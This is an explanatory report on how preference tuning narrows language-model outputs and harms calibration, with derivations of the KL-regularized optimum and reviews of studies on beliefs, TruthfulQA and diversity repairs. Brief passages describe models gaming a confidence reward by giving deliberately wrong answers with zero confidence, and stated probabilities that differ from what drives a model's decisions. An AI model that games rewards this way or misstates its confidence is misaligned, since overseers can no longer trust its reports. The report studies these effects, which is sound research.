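# Mode collapse and entropy loss after preference tuning: can a language model's beliefs still be read from its outputs?

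## What would it mean to read a language model's beliefs from its outputs?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the ways a text might continue. When the text is the opening of a sentence about a coin toss, an election or a diagnosis, these probabilities look like a forecast. But to make the chatbots that most people use, developers train a language model further, towards answers that people like. This training tends to narrow the output to a few answers, an effect known as mode collapse, and it often leaves the probabilities overconfident. Whether the model still contains a forecast after this training is partly an empirical question. The answer also depends on what "belief" means, and researchers use the word for at least three different things.

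### From scores to text, and from text to chatbot

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into token probabilities, which add up to 1. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

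Users can make the draw more or less random by setting the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. A 70/30 split between "heads" and "tails" becomes roughly 84/16 at temperature 0.5 and 60/40 at temperature 2. Near temperature 0, the model almost always outputs the most likely token. Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the probability-weighted average of −log₂ p over the possible outcomes, which gives 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.88 bits for the 70/30 split, and 0 for a certainty.

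Developers build a base model by training a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Further training turns it into a tuned model. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the next token in example answers to instructions. Preference tuning follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Both methods normally include a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. The KL weight, β, sets the strength of that penalty, so a smaller β means stronger tuning. For mathematics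 or code, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer instead of from people.

### Log loss and rewards pull in different directions

The next-token task comes with a score called log loss. On each token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network had given to the token that actually came next. Suppose that texts with a certain opening continue with "heads" 70% of the time and with "tails" otherwise. A network that puts probability q on "heads" then has an average loss of

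−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

At q = 0.7 the average loss is 0.611 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). At q = 0.99 the loss is only 0.01 when "heads" comes up but 4.6 when "tails" does, so the average rises to 1.389. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which only q = 0.7 satisfies. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the average loss, as it does here. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also proper.

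Suppose we replace the loss with a reward of 1 for a guess that matches the outcome and 0 otherwise. A model that outputs "heads" with probability q then receives an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases linearly with q, so the average reward is highest at q = 1, when the model always outputs "heads".

| Probability on "heads" | Entropy (bits) | Average log loss (nats) | Average reward |
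|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0.70 |

Sampling in proportion to the true odds earns 0.58, while always answering "heads" earns 0.70. The reward keeps growing as the probability of "tails" shrinks, although the coin has not changed. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, add a complication: log loss can teach the same habit. If the training examples are themselves best guesses, as the answers in an SFT dataset may well be, then a faithful model of those examples also puts nearly everything on "heads". Log loss makes a model honest about its data, whatever the data happen to be. (People, they note, tend to randomize even when they are trying to predict, so human guesses would not all be "heads".)

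The coin argument assumes that a network reaches the exact minimum of its loss, which real networks never do. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that it is enough for training to leave no simple change that would lower the loss. Suppose a base model puts 70% on its favourite answer to certain questions, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability off the favourite would lower the loss, and the change is simple enough that training should already have made it. The argument requires that the network can in effect predict, before the first word of an answer, which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this kind of calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements, but it remains a plausible assumption that training removes them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a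 similar argument and also treats calibration as a natural product of the base model's objective.

### Calibration, entropy and variety can fail separately

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so seven in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right. On the other 40 its confidence is 60%, and 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Researchers commonly sort answers into ten groups by confidence.

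A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example was right 69 times in all, so giving 69% confidence on every question would bring its ECE to zero. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show that a model can do badly on both measures after reinforcement learning, and that this is due more to the reward than to reinforcement learning itself. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always claimed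 certainty and was wrong 37% of the time would get the same scores. The base model's ECE was even worse, at 0.53, largely because it was wrong more often. When they subtracted a Brier penalty on the stated confidence from the reward, the ECE fell to 0.03 and accuracy was nearly unchanged at 62.1%.

The Brier score was chosen because log loss can reward deliberately wrong answers. With log loss as the penalty, a model could do best by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. That scores 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193. Under the Brier penalty, the honest answer scores 0.25 and the wrong one still scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of these combined rewards and demonstrates gaming of the confidence term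 on practical datasets.

Preference tuning often brings mode collapse, lower entropy and poorer calibration at once, and it is easy to treat them as one phenomenon. They come apart quite readily:

- Entropy falls and calibration stays good whenever a model learns a fact. A model that goes from 50/50 between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia to 99% on Canberra has dropped from 1 bit to 0.08, and nobody should want the lost entropy back.
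- Calibration can go while entropy stays put. A model that gives "tails" 70% for the coin above still has an entropy of 0.88 bits.
- A model that answers "apple" whenever someone asks it to name a fruit has collapsed onto one mode. Its calibration has not suffered, because every fruit is a correct answer and there is no error rate to compare with.
- A model that tells one joke in a thousand different wordings has also collapsed, yet the entropy of its text, measured over tokens, may be high.

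Lowering a model's entropy can even improve the model. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a definition under which a model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own output equals its log loss on real text. The coin forecast of 0.7 meets this definition, since both values are 0.611 nats. The forecast of 0.99 does not, since its entropy of 0.056 nats is far below its loss of 1.389. But 2020 research reviewed in the paper found the opposite error in language models, whose entropy per token rose above the loss as they generated longer passages. Reducing such a model's entropy somewhat would bring its output closer to the text it imitates.

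Damage to calibration can also be easy to correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that RLHF models looked miscalibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests once the temperature was adjusted. Changing the temperature rescales the probabilities without changing the order of the options, so in those cases the ranking had survived and only the scale was off.

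### Three things that "belief" can mean

The simplest candidate for a language model's belief is its prediction of what text comes next. A base model's token probabilities are predictions of this kind, and they reflect the habits of the people who wrote the text. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Text predictions match probabilities about the world only when the text consists of faithful reports by people who saw the outcome. An exam paper with its answer key comes close to that, but most text on the internet does not.

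Another candidate is a credence, the philosophers' term for a degree of confidence that a statement is true. Token probabilities are not themselves credences, because they attach to fragments of words rather than whole propositions. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes deriving a credence from them by asking the model whether p is true. The credence is the total probability of every way of assenting ("yes", "sure", "indeed") divided by the total probability of every way of assenting or dissenting. If a model puts 36% on assent, 4% on dissent and 60% on changing the subject, its credence in p is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9. Kadavath and colleagues use a similar measure, the probability that a model assigns to a proposed answer being true.

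One can compute such a number for any model, but Hofweber and colleagues doubt that it measures belief in a base model. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a base model's internal state is defective only if it predicts text badly, even if it misrepresents the world. Training that rewards truthfulness can make truth a standard for those states too. On this view, tuning may create beliefs rather than distort ones the base model already had. They acknowledge a weakness in the argument, which is that human raters reward what they take to be true, whether or not it is. The argument also matters less to someone who only wants usable forecasts. Keeling and Street (2024) raise a more practical doubt in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Even if models do have credences, the experimental techniques that researchers use to assess those credences may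 not track them.

The remaining candidate starts from what a system does. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would accept a bet. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a coin lands heads is acting on a probability of 0.7, whatever they say. According to Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey held that a degree of belief, like an interval of time, has no precise meaning until one specifies how to measure it. Philosophers now call the general position interpretationism, which is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make good sense of its actions, assuming the system is rational.

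Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this position. For each of 500 cases in a given domain, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, they gave a model 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a scale, and thirteen for decisions, most of them at varying stakes. They fitted a single hidden number per case and checked whether the number inferred from some of the responses predicted the others. For highly capable models it did, with a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95, where 1 means the predictions always ordered the outcomes correctly and 0.5 is chance. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions tracked the hidden number, but noisily, and the point at which they switched decisions depended on whether the prompt described a bet or a medical cost.

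A probability that explains an agent's choices can still be wrong about the world. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a model's stated probability is accurate from whether it reflects the belief the model acts on. The paper tests the second question on clinical tasks from four medical settings. If the stated probability contains all the information behind the model's decision, the decision should add no information about whether the patient has the disease. The decisions did add information, though only a little for the strongest models.

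Researchers use the word "belief" more loosely than these distinctions suggest. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), for example, uses "model belief" to mean the token probabilities a model assigns to the options when it makes a choice. These probabilities describe what the model is likely to pick, and they differed from the choice probabilities the model stated when asked.

### TruthfulQA, where likely text and true statements diverge

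For many questions the most likely continuation is also true, so you can't see the difference between a text prediction and a credence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to reveal this difference, choosing questions that some people would answer falsely because of a superstition or misconception. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the training text. A better model of text should produce these falsehoods more often. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

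The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. The researchers had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biases the comparison against that model. But larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, which played no part in the filtering.

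OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The base model scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but its score rose by a wide margin after RLHF. The tuned model answered, contrary to the proverb, that you can teach an old dog new tricks, although it still picked Presley as the surname of a guitarist called Elvis whose father was an actor (the answer is Perkins).

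The natural reading is that the base model already contained much of the relevant knowledge but was predicting what people write, and that RLHF shifted the target towards what is true. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had leaked into the RLHF data, so part of the gain could come from training on the test questions. Kadavath and colleagues give better evidence that base models have this knowledge without tuning. They showed base models the TruthfulQA options with letters beside them, as in an exam. In that format the probabilities were well calibrated, and larger models did no worse than smaller ones. The text now resembled an exam with an answer key rather than a page of popular beliefs, so predicting it required predicting the correct answer.

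GPT-4's answers became more truthful after RLHF, but its confidence became less reliable. Calibration plots in the same GPT-4 report show that the base model's confidence on exam questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training weakened the match.

What an outsider can recover from such a model depends on their access to it and on the sense of belief. Samples are the easiest evidence to get, but the crudest. A hundred draws fix a true 70% only to within about nine percentage points, and they will almost never show an answer with a one-in-a-million chance. Token probabilities reveal even very rare options directly, but the companies that run closed models often withhold them. A series of choices requires only ordinary answers, but the outsider must be able to vary the stakes. All three can be used for behavioural extraction, which means recovering a predictive model from what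 a system does, without looking at its internal activations. Suppose a tuned model answers "heads" every time. The 70% probability of heads might persist in a token probability for "tails" that tuning has shrunk by a known rule, in the figure the model gives when someone asks for the odds, or in the price at which it switches sides on a bet. The rest of this report examines which of these can still be recovered after tuning, and whether the result is a forecast of text, a credence or only a consistent way of choosing.

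## Why does preference tuning concentrate probability on few answers?

In the coin example, always answering "heads" earned the most reward. Preference tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities, so the optimum no longer puts all the probability on one answer. A short derivation shows exactly where the optimum lies. At the penalty weights that developers usually choose, it is still fairly close to certainty.

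### The objective has an exact solution

Suppose someone asks a model to recommend a pet. The base model answers "dog" with probability 0.6, "cat" with probability 0.3 and "rabbit" with probability 0.1. A reward model scores these answers 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. Write b(y) for the base probability of an answer y, p(y) for its tuned probability and r(y) for its reward. The aim of preference tuning is to find the p that maximizes

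J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/b(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the base model, which is zero if the two agree and grows as they part. (In practice developers usually measure the penalty from the SFT model, in which case b stands for that model's probabilities.)

At β = 0.1, a model that keeps its base probabilities scores J = 0.92. A model that always answers "dog" has an average reward of 1 but a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, so it scores 0.949. The best model lies between them. To find it, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, fold the reward into the logarithm, using the fact that r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β):

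J = −β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (b(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of b(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns these products into a proper probability distribution,

p\*(y) = b(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes J = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p\*), where the last term is the divergence of p from p\*. The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the one and only optimum. DPO has the same optimum.

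Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes Z:

p\*(y₁)/p\*(y₂) = [b(y₁)/b(y₂)] × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β].

The base model gives "dog" twice the probability of "cat", and "dog" has 0.1 more reward. Tuning multiplies the 2 to 1 odds by exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is e, about 2.7, so the tuned odds are 5.4 to 1. At β = 0.02 it is e⁵, about 148, so the tuned odds are 297 to 1.

| | "Dog" | "Cat" | "Rabbit" | Entropy (bits) | Average reward |
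|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.920 |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.155 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.984 |
| Tuned, β = 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 2 in a trillion | 0.03 | 0.9997 |

Tuning at β = 0.1 achieves most of the available gain in reward, raising it by 0.064 over the base model. Lowering β to 0.02 adds only another 0.016 and removes nearly all the remaining entropy.

How much tuning concentrates probability depends on the size of the reward gaps relative to β, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. We therefore can't tell whether a β of 0.02 is strong or weak without knowing the scale of the rewards. The ratio formula also suggests that someone who knew the rewards and β could undo the effect of tuning by dividing out the exponential, which a later section discusses.

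### Small reward gaps, and no reward gap at all

The first of two consequences that GX-Chen and colleagues draw from the ratio formula is that the ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their rewards. They describe a β of 0.001 as common in reinforcement learning for language models. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the base model and differ by 0.1 in reward, the higher-scoring one ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or more than 10⁴³ times. Few reward models are accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to mean much, but at the optimum it leaves the lower-scoring answer with almost no probability.

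Reward and base probability can also favour different answers, and β then determines which answer is more probable after tuning. Two answers tie when their reward gap equals β times the gap in their base log probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy model with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a base log probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a base log probability of −5.95, so they should tie at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. When they trained the model, its most probable output switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

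The second consequence is that answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the base model, whatever β is, because the exponential is 1 when the rewards are equal. Equal rewards are normal in mathematics and code, where a program gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. If the question above were "name a pet that eats meat", "dog" and "cat" would earn 1 and "rabbit" would earn 0. At small β, the tuned model would answer "dog" two-thirds of the time and "cat" one-third, which keeps the base model's odds of 2 to 1. If the base odds had been 1,000 to 1, they would have stayed there however weak the penalty was.

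GX-Chen and colleagues count both cases as collapse, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. They argue that a collapsed model has usually solved its training problem correctly, and that a better optimizer or more computing power would only bring it closer to the collapsed solution. This is convincing when the rewards are unequal. When they are equal, "collapse" is a harsh word, because the formula gives the base model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. That distribution may disappoint someone who wants varied output, but it still directly shows the base model's 2 to 1 odds for "dog" against "cat".

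Some researchers have hoped to avoid collapse by reversing the penalty, so that it measures the divergence of the base model from the tuned one. This "forward" penalty is large when the tuned model drops answers that the base model could give. Its optimum is p(y) = β b(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this distribution can also concentrate on one answer, and they conclude that the direction of the penalty matters less than β and the rewards. In the pet example at β = 0.02, the forward penalty gives probabilities of 0.943, 0.053 and 0.004. "Dog" still dominates, but the 0.004 for "rabbit" compares with two in a trillion under the usual penalty. The choice of penalty may therefore matter a great deal when measuring rare answers, even if it makes little difference to a user who wants variety.

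### Raters' majorities and raters' tastes

So far the rewards have been given numbers. In RLHF they come from people's comparisons, normally through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. If a share s of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, the reward model that fits them best has a gap of ln[s/(1 − s)]. Put that gap into the ratio formula, and the tuned odds are

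[b(y₁)/b(y₂)] × [s/(1 − s)]^(1/β).

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove an equivalent result and interpret it in terms of voting. They report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the odds that a rater prefers one answer to another to a power between 10 and 100. If the base model gives two answers equal probability and 80% of raters prefer one of them, then at β = 0.1 the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, and the tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

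Much narrower majorities grow too. At β = 0.1 a 55% majority becomes 88%. At β = 0.01 even a 51% majority becomes 98%.

Preference tuning also concentrates probability in the coin example, even if the raters and the reward model make no errors. Suppose that raters know how each toss came out and prefer whichever guess was right, so "heads" wins 70% of their comparisons, and the reward model learns this frequency exactly. At β = 0.1, a base model that starts at 70/30 ends up with odds of about 11,000 to 1. The last step of training raises the reward model's 70/30 odds to the tenth power and multiplies the result by the base model's own odds.

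Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why raters disagree. If they have different values, it removes the minority's answers from the output, but if they are careless, it works like a majority vote and removes their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues concede that carelessness matters in practice, because raters disagreed 37% of the time in the study's preference dataset and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise. Their result also assumes that tuning reaches its optimum and that the reward model fits the raters perfectly, so 99.9999% is better read as showing which way tuning shifts probabilities than as a forecast for any particular chatbot.

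Raters can also have tastes in common that have nothing to do with quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes that people favour typical text, because familiar and easily processed wording feels better and truer to them. The paper models the reward as true quality plus α ln b(y), with the base model's log probability standing in for typicality. The optimum then becomes

b(y) × exp[(true quality + α ln b(y))/β] = b(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

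The last factor is the same for answers of equal quality, so among them the tuned distribution is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β) to whole answers. If the three pets are equally good and α equals β, the exponent is 2, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

When a program that checks answers gives every correct one the same reward, tuning leaves their relative odds unchanged. But people comparing equally good answers may still prefer the more familiar one, and a small β magnifies that preference, so tuning can concentrate probability on familiar answers even when others are just as good.

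*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset. Raters had given both answers in each pair the same mark for correctness. Answers that were more probable under a base model received higher marks for overall helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

That is good evidence that the bias exists, and weaker evidence about its size. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing may well be more probable too. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer. For a one-word answer these are about the same thing. Taken at face value, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7, which would lift "dog" from 60% to 99%. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token amounts to only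 0.0057 in the formula, and the exponent falls to 1.06. Typicality bias could thus be a strong force on short answers and a faint one on the exact wording of long ones. (The paper's remedy is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities, a method that has a section of its own below.)

### Training does not always arrive at the optimum

One experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits their formula poorly. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to pick a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between the two numbers. Yet with ordinary training, across several values of β, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single number. In most of those runs the number was 1, which was already the more likely answer under the base model.

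The penalty was probably too weak to matter. If a model starts with an even split between the two numbers, giving up one of them incurs a penalty of β ln 2, which is 0.0007 at β = 0.001 and 0.02 at β = 0.03. The reward for a valid answer is 1, so any push towards one number during training could easily outweigh the penalty.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, think the push comes from maximizing average reward itself. Their model of training is simple: a softmax over whole answers, whose scores move smoothly in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. Call an answer's reward minus the current average its advantage, a(y). They prove that

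d/dt ln[p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = p(y₁) a(y₁) − p(y₂) a(y₂).

When two answers have the same positive advantage, training raises the probability of the likelier one more, because the model samples it more often and each sample reinforces it.

In the question about meat-eating pets, "dog" and "cat" earn a reward of 1, "rabbit" earns 0, and there is no penalty. As training makes "rabbit" less likely, both correct answers have the same positive advantage, but "dog" gains probability faster because it starts with twice as much as "cat". The odds of "dog" against "cat" are 2 to 1 when "rabbit" is at 10%, about 4 to 1 when it has fallen to 1%, and about 10 to 1 at 0.1%. This drift doesn't increase the reward, since any split between the two correct answers would earn the same.

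Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, which is slightly overstated. If every answer earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and exact training leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the drift requires a worse answer to compare with. They also state that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective to one with a single optimum, at which "dog" leads "cat" by 2 to 1. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that the penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning to succeed. That version is compatible with the ratio formula, because the pressure acts during training, while the formula describes where training would settle if it ran to completion with the penalty in place.

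Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept that reinforcement learning aims at a target distribution but attribute collapse to how it approaches that target. The usual objective minimizes KL(p‖p\*), which heavily penalizes answers that the target excludes but only lightly penalizes leaving out answers that it includes. A model that cannot match the target exactly may therefore settle on part of it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens only to inflexible models, and that a flexible enough model can match the target however one measures the divergence. Their argument establishes what is possible at the optimum, but it does not explain why training lost one of the two numbers in their runs with 1 and 2, when the target included both.

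Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the penalty rules out collapse. They train one model to insert subtle errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them, and they want to keep the first from repeating a single trick. They derive the same optimum p\*, which multiplies b(y) by an exponential. Because an exponential is always positive, the optimum gives every answer some probability if the base model does, as a softmax ensures. They conclude that the model cannot collapse onto a single answer or a small set of answers.

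The proof is correct for finite rewards, but it rules out collapse only in the strict sense of all the probability going to one answer. At β = 0.02 all three pets have positive probability, but 100 samples have a 71% chance of all being "dog", and a billion samples have about one chance in 400 of containing even one "rabbit". For a user, the model has effectively collapsed. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the distribution concentrates on the best answers as the penalty shrinks.

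The theorem is much more useful to someone who can read token probabilities, because even a very small probability carries information if it isn't zero. This is why the condition that rewards be finite matters. If every rater prefers one answer to another, s is 1, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and the optimum gives the losing answer a probability of exactly zero at any β. Real training stops long before that, so how far the losing answer's probability has fallen depends on when training stopped, and the formula can't be used to calculate it.

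### The proposed repairs do not bring back the base model

Three of these papers also propose a changed objective that would keep probability on more answers. In the pet example, a more varied model is not closer to its base model, so its probabilities are not a better guide to what the base model predicted.

GX-Chen and colleagues alter the rewards, in a method they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Choose a threshold for a good answer, and take as the anchor z the good answer that the base model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

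r(z) + β[ln b(z) − ln b(y)].

The extra term cancels the base model's preference, so all good answers become equally likely. With a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.1, the anchor is "dog", and the reward for "cat" rises from 0.9 to 1 + 0.1 ln 2, or about 1.07. "Dog" and "cat" now each get almost exactly half the probability.

Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards entropy, and the other penalizes answers that have low probability under the base model. In the ordinary objective, both parts have the weight β. In their version, called Soft Preference Learning, the entropy part has a larger weight, w, and the optimum is proportional to b(y)^(β/w) × exp(r(y)/w). At w = 1, the raters' shares are no longer raised to a high power, so an 80% majority stays near 80%. But the base model's probabilities are raised to the power β, which flattens them almost completely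 when β is 0.1.

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, which removes the advantage that likely answers have in training. Without a KL penalty, probabilities proportional to the rewards are then a fixed point of training, and they do not depend on the base model.

| | "Dog" | "Cat" | "Rabbit" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
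| Base model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.30 |
| Ordinary objective, β = 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.155 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 0.4997 | 0.4997 | 0.0006 | 1.01 |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, w = 1 | 0.425 | 0.359 | 0.216 | 1.53 |
| Reward divided by probability | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.208 | 1.53 |

Two of the repairs leave the model with more entropy than it had before tuning, and none preserves the 2-to-1 odds between "dog" and "cat". A forecaster would have particular reason to avoid MARA, because it gives "heads" and "tails" equal probability if both count as good answers, regardless of what the base model had learned about the coin.

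The repairs do make output more varied, to different degrees. With MARA, many of the runs on the random-integer task learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended questions. Out of ten answers to a prompt, 4.0 were really different for the untuned model, 4.0 after GRPO (a standard reinforcement learning method), and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25. Every tuned version scored lower than the untuned model on one other measure of variety in meaning.

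Soft Preference Learning helped most where trying different approaches is useful. On hard school mathematics problems, it solved 10% more than DPO with 128 attempts allowed. Ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium problems. Slocum and colleagues also found that quality began to decline before w reached 1.

Sinha and colleagues report the largest gains. They used puzzles where many hypotheses fit the same evidence and the full list of valid ones is known. Models trained with GRPO found 16% of the valid causal graphs and 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures. Models trained with rewards divided by probability found 44% and 90%.

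## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training?

The formulas above explain why preference tuning concentrates probability, but preference tuning is usually only the last stage of training. Measurements on real models show that much of the variety can disappear earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. The first well-known case of mode collapse in a language model turned out to come from supervised fine-tuning.

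### The text-davinci-002 episode

In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher called janus compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-002. Given a prompt for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the tuned model put far more on 97 than on other numbers. Rewording the prompt changed the most likely number, but that number generally had between 10% and 70% of the probability. The bias persisted even when the prompt described a fair die whose result the speaker only had to report. However, the tuned model's distribution was fairly flat again when the prompt imitated a Python session.

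janus blamed RLHF, and so did many readers. OpenAI's documentation later showed that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF at all. OpenAI had trained it by SFT, on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. The RLHF model was its successor, text-davinci-003.

In a follow-up in early 2023, another researcher tried the random-number prompts on text-davinci-003 and did not find the preference for 97. The base model did not have consistently higher entropy across four prompts, and on a fifth it had the lowest entropy of the three models compared. The researcher argued that RLHF has no special tendency to cause collapse, because its KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point and ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. This evidence was also thin, since it came from only five prompts and OpenAI's interface showed only the largest token probabilities.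 In addition, at least one experienced user found text-davinci-003 by far the more repetitive of the two at poetry.

SFT on highly rated outputs can look like RLHF. Suppose a developer samples answers from a base model, keeps the top-rated ones and trains on them. If a share s(y) of the samples of answer y pass, a model that perfectly imitates the remaining data gives y a probability proportional to b(y) × s(y). This is the RLHF optimum with s(y) in place of exp(r(y)/β). For the 70/30 coin, if raters pass only guesses that came true, one round of filtering raises "heads" from 70% to 84%, and a second raises it to 93%. OpenAI's rated samples also came mostly from models that it had already tuned, so RLHF may have shaped text-davinci-002 indirectly. Narrow output alone isn't enough to identify the method that produced it, and knowing the last training method may not be enough either.

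### Comparisons that hold the base model fixed

A fairer test applies different kinds of training to the same base model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) did this early on in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, comparing SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. On summarization, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, by measures of wording and of meaning. On instruction following, they found no meaningful difference in variety. Models trained with RLHF performed better on inputs unlike the training data.

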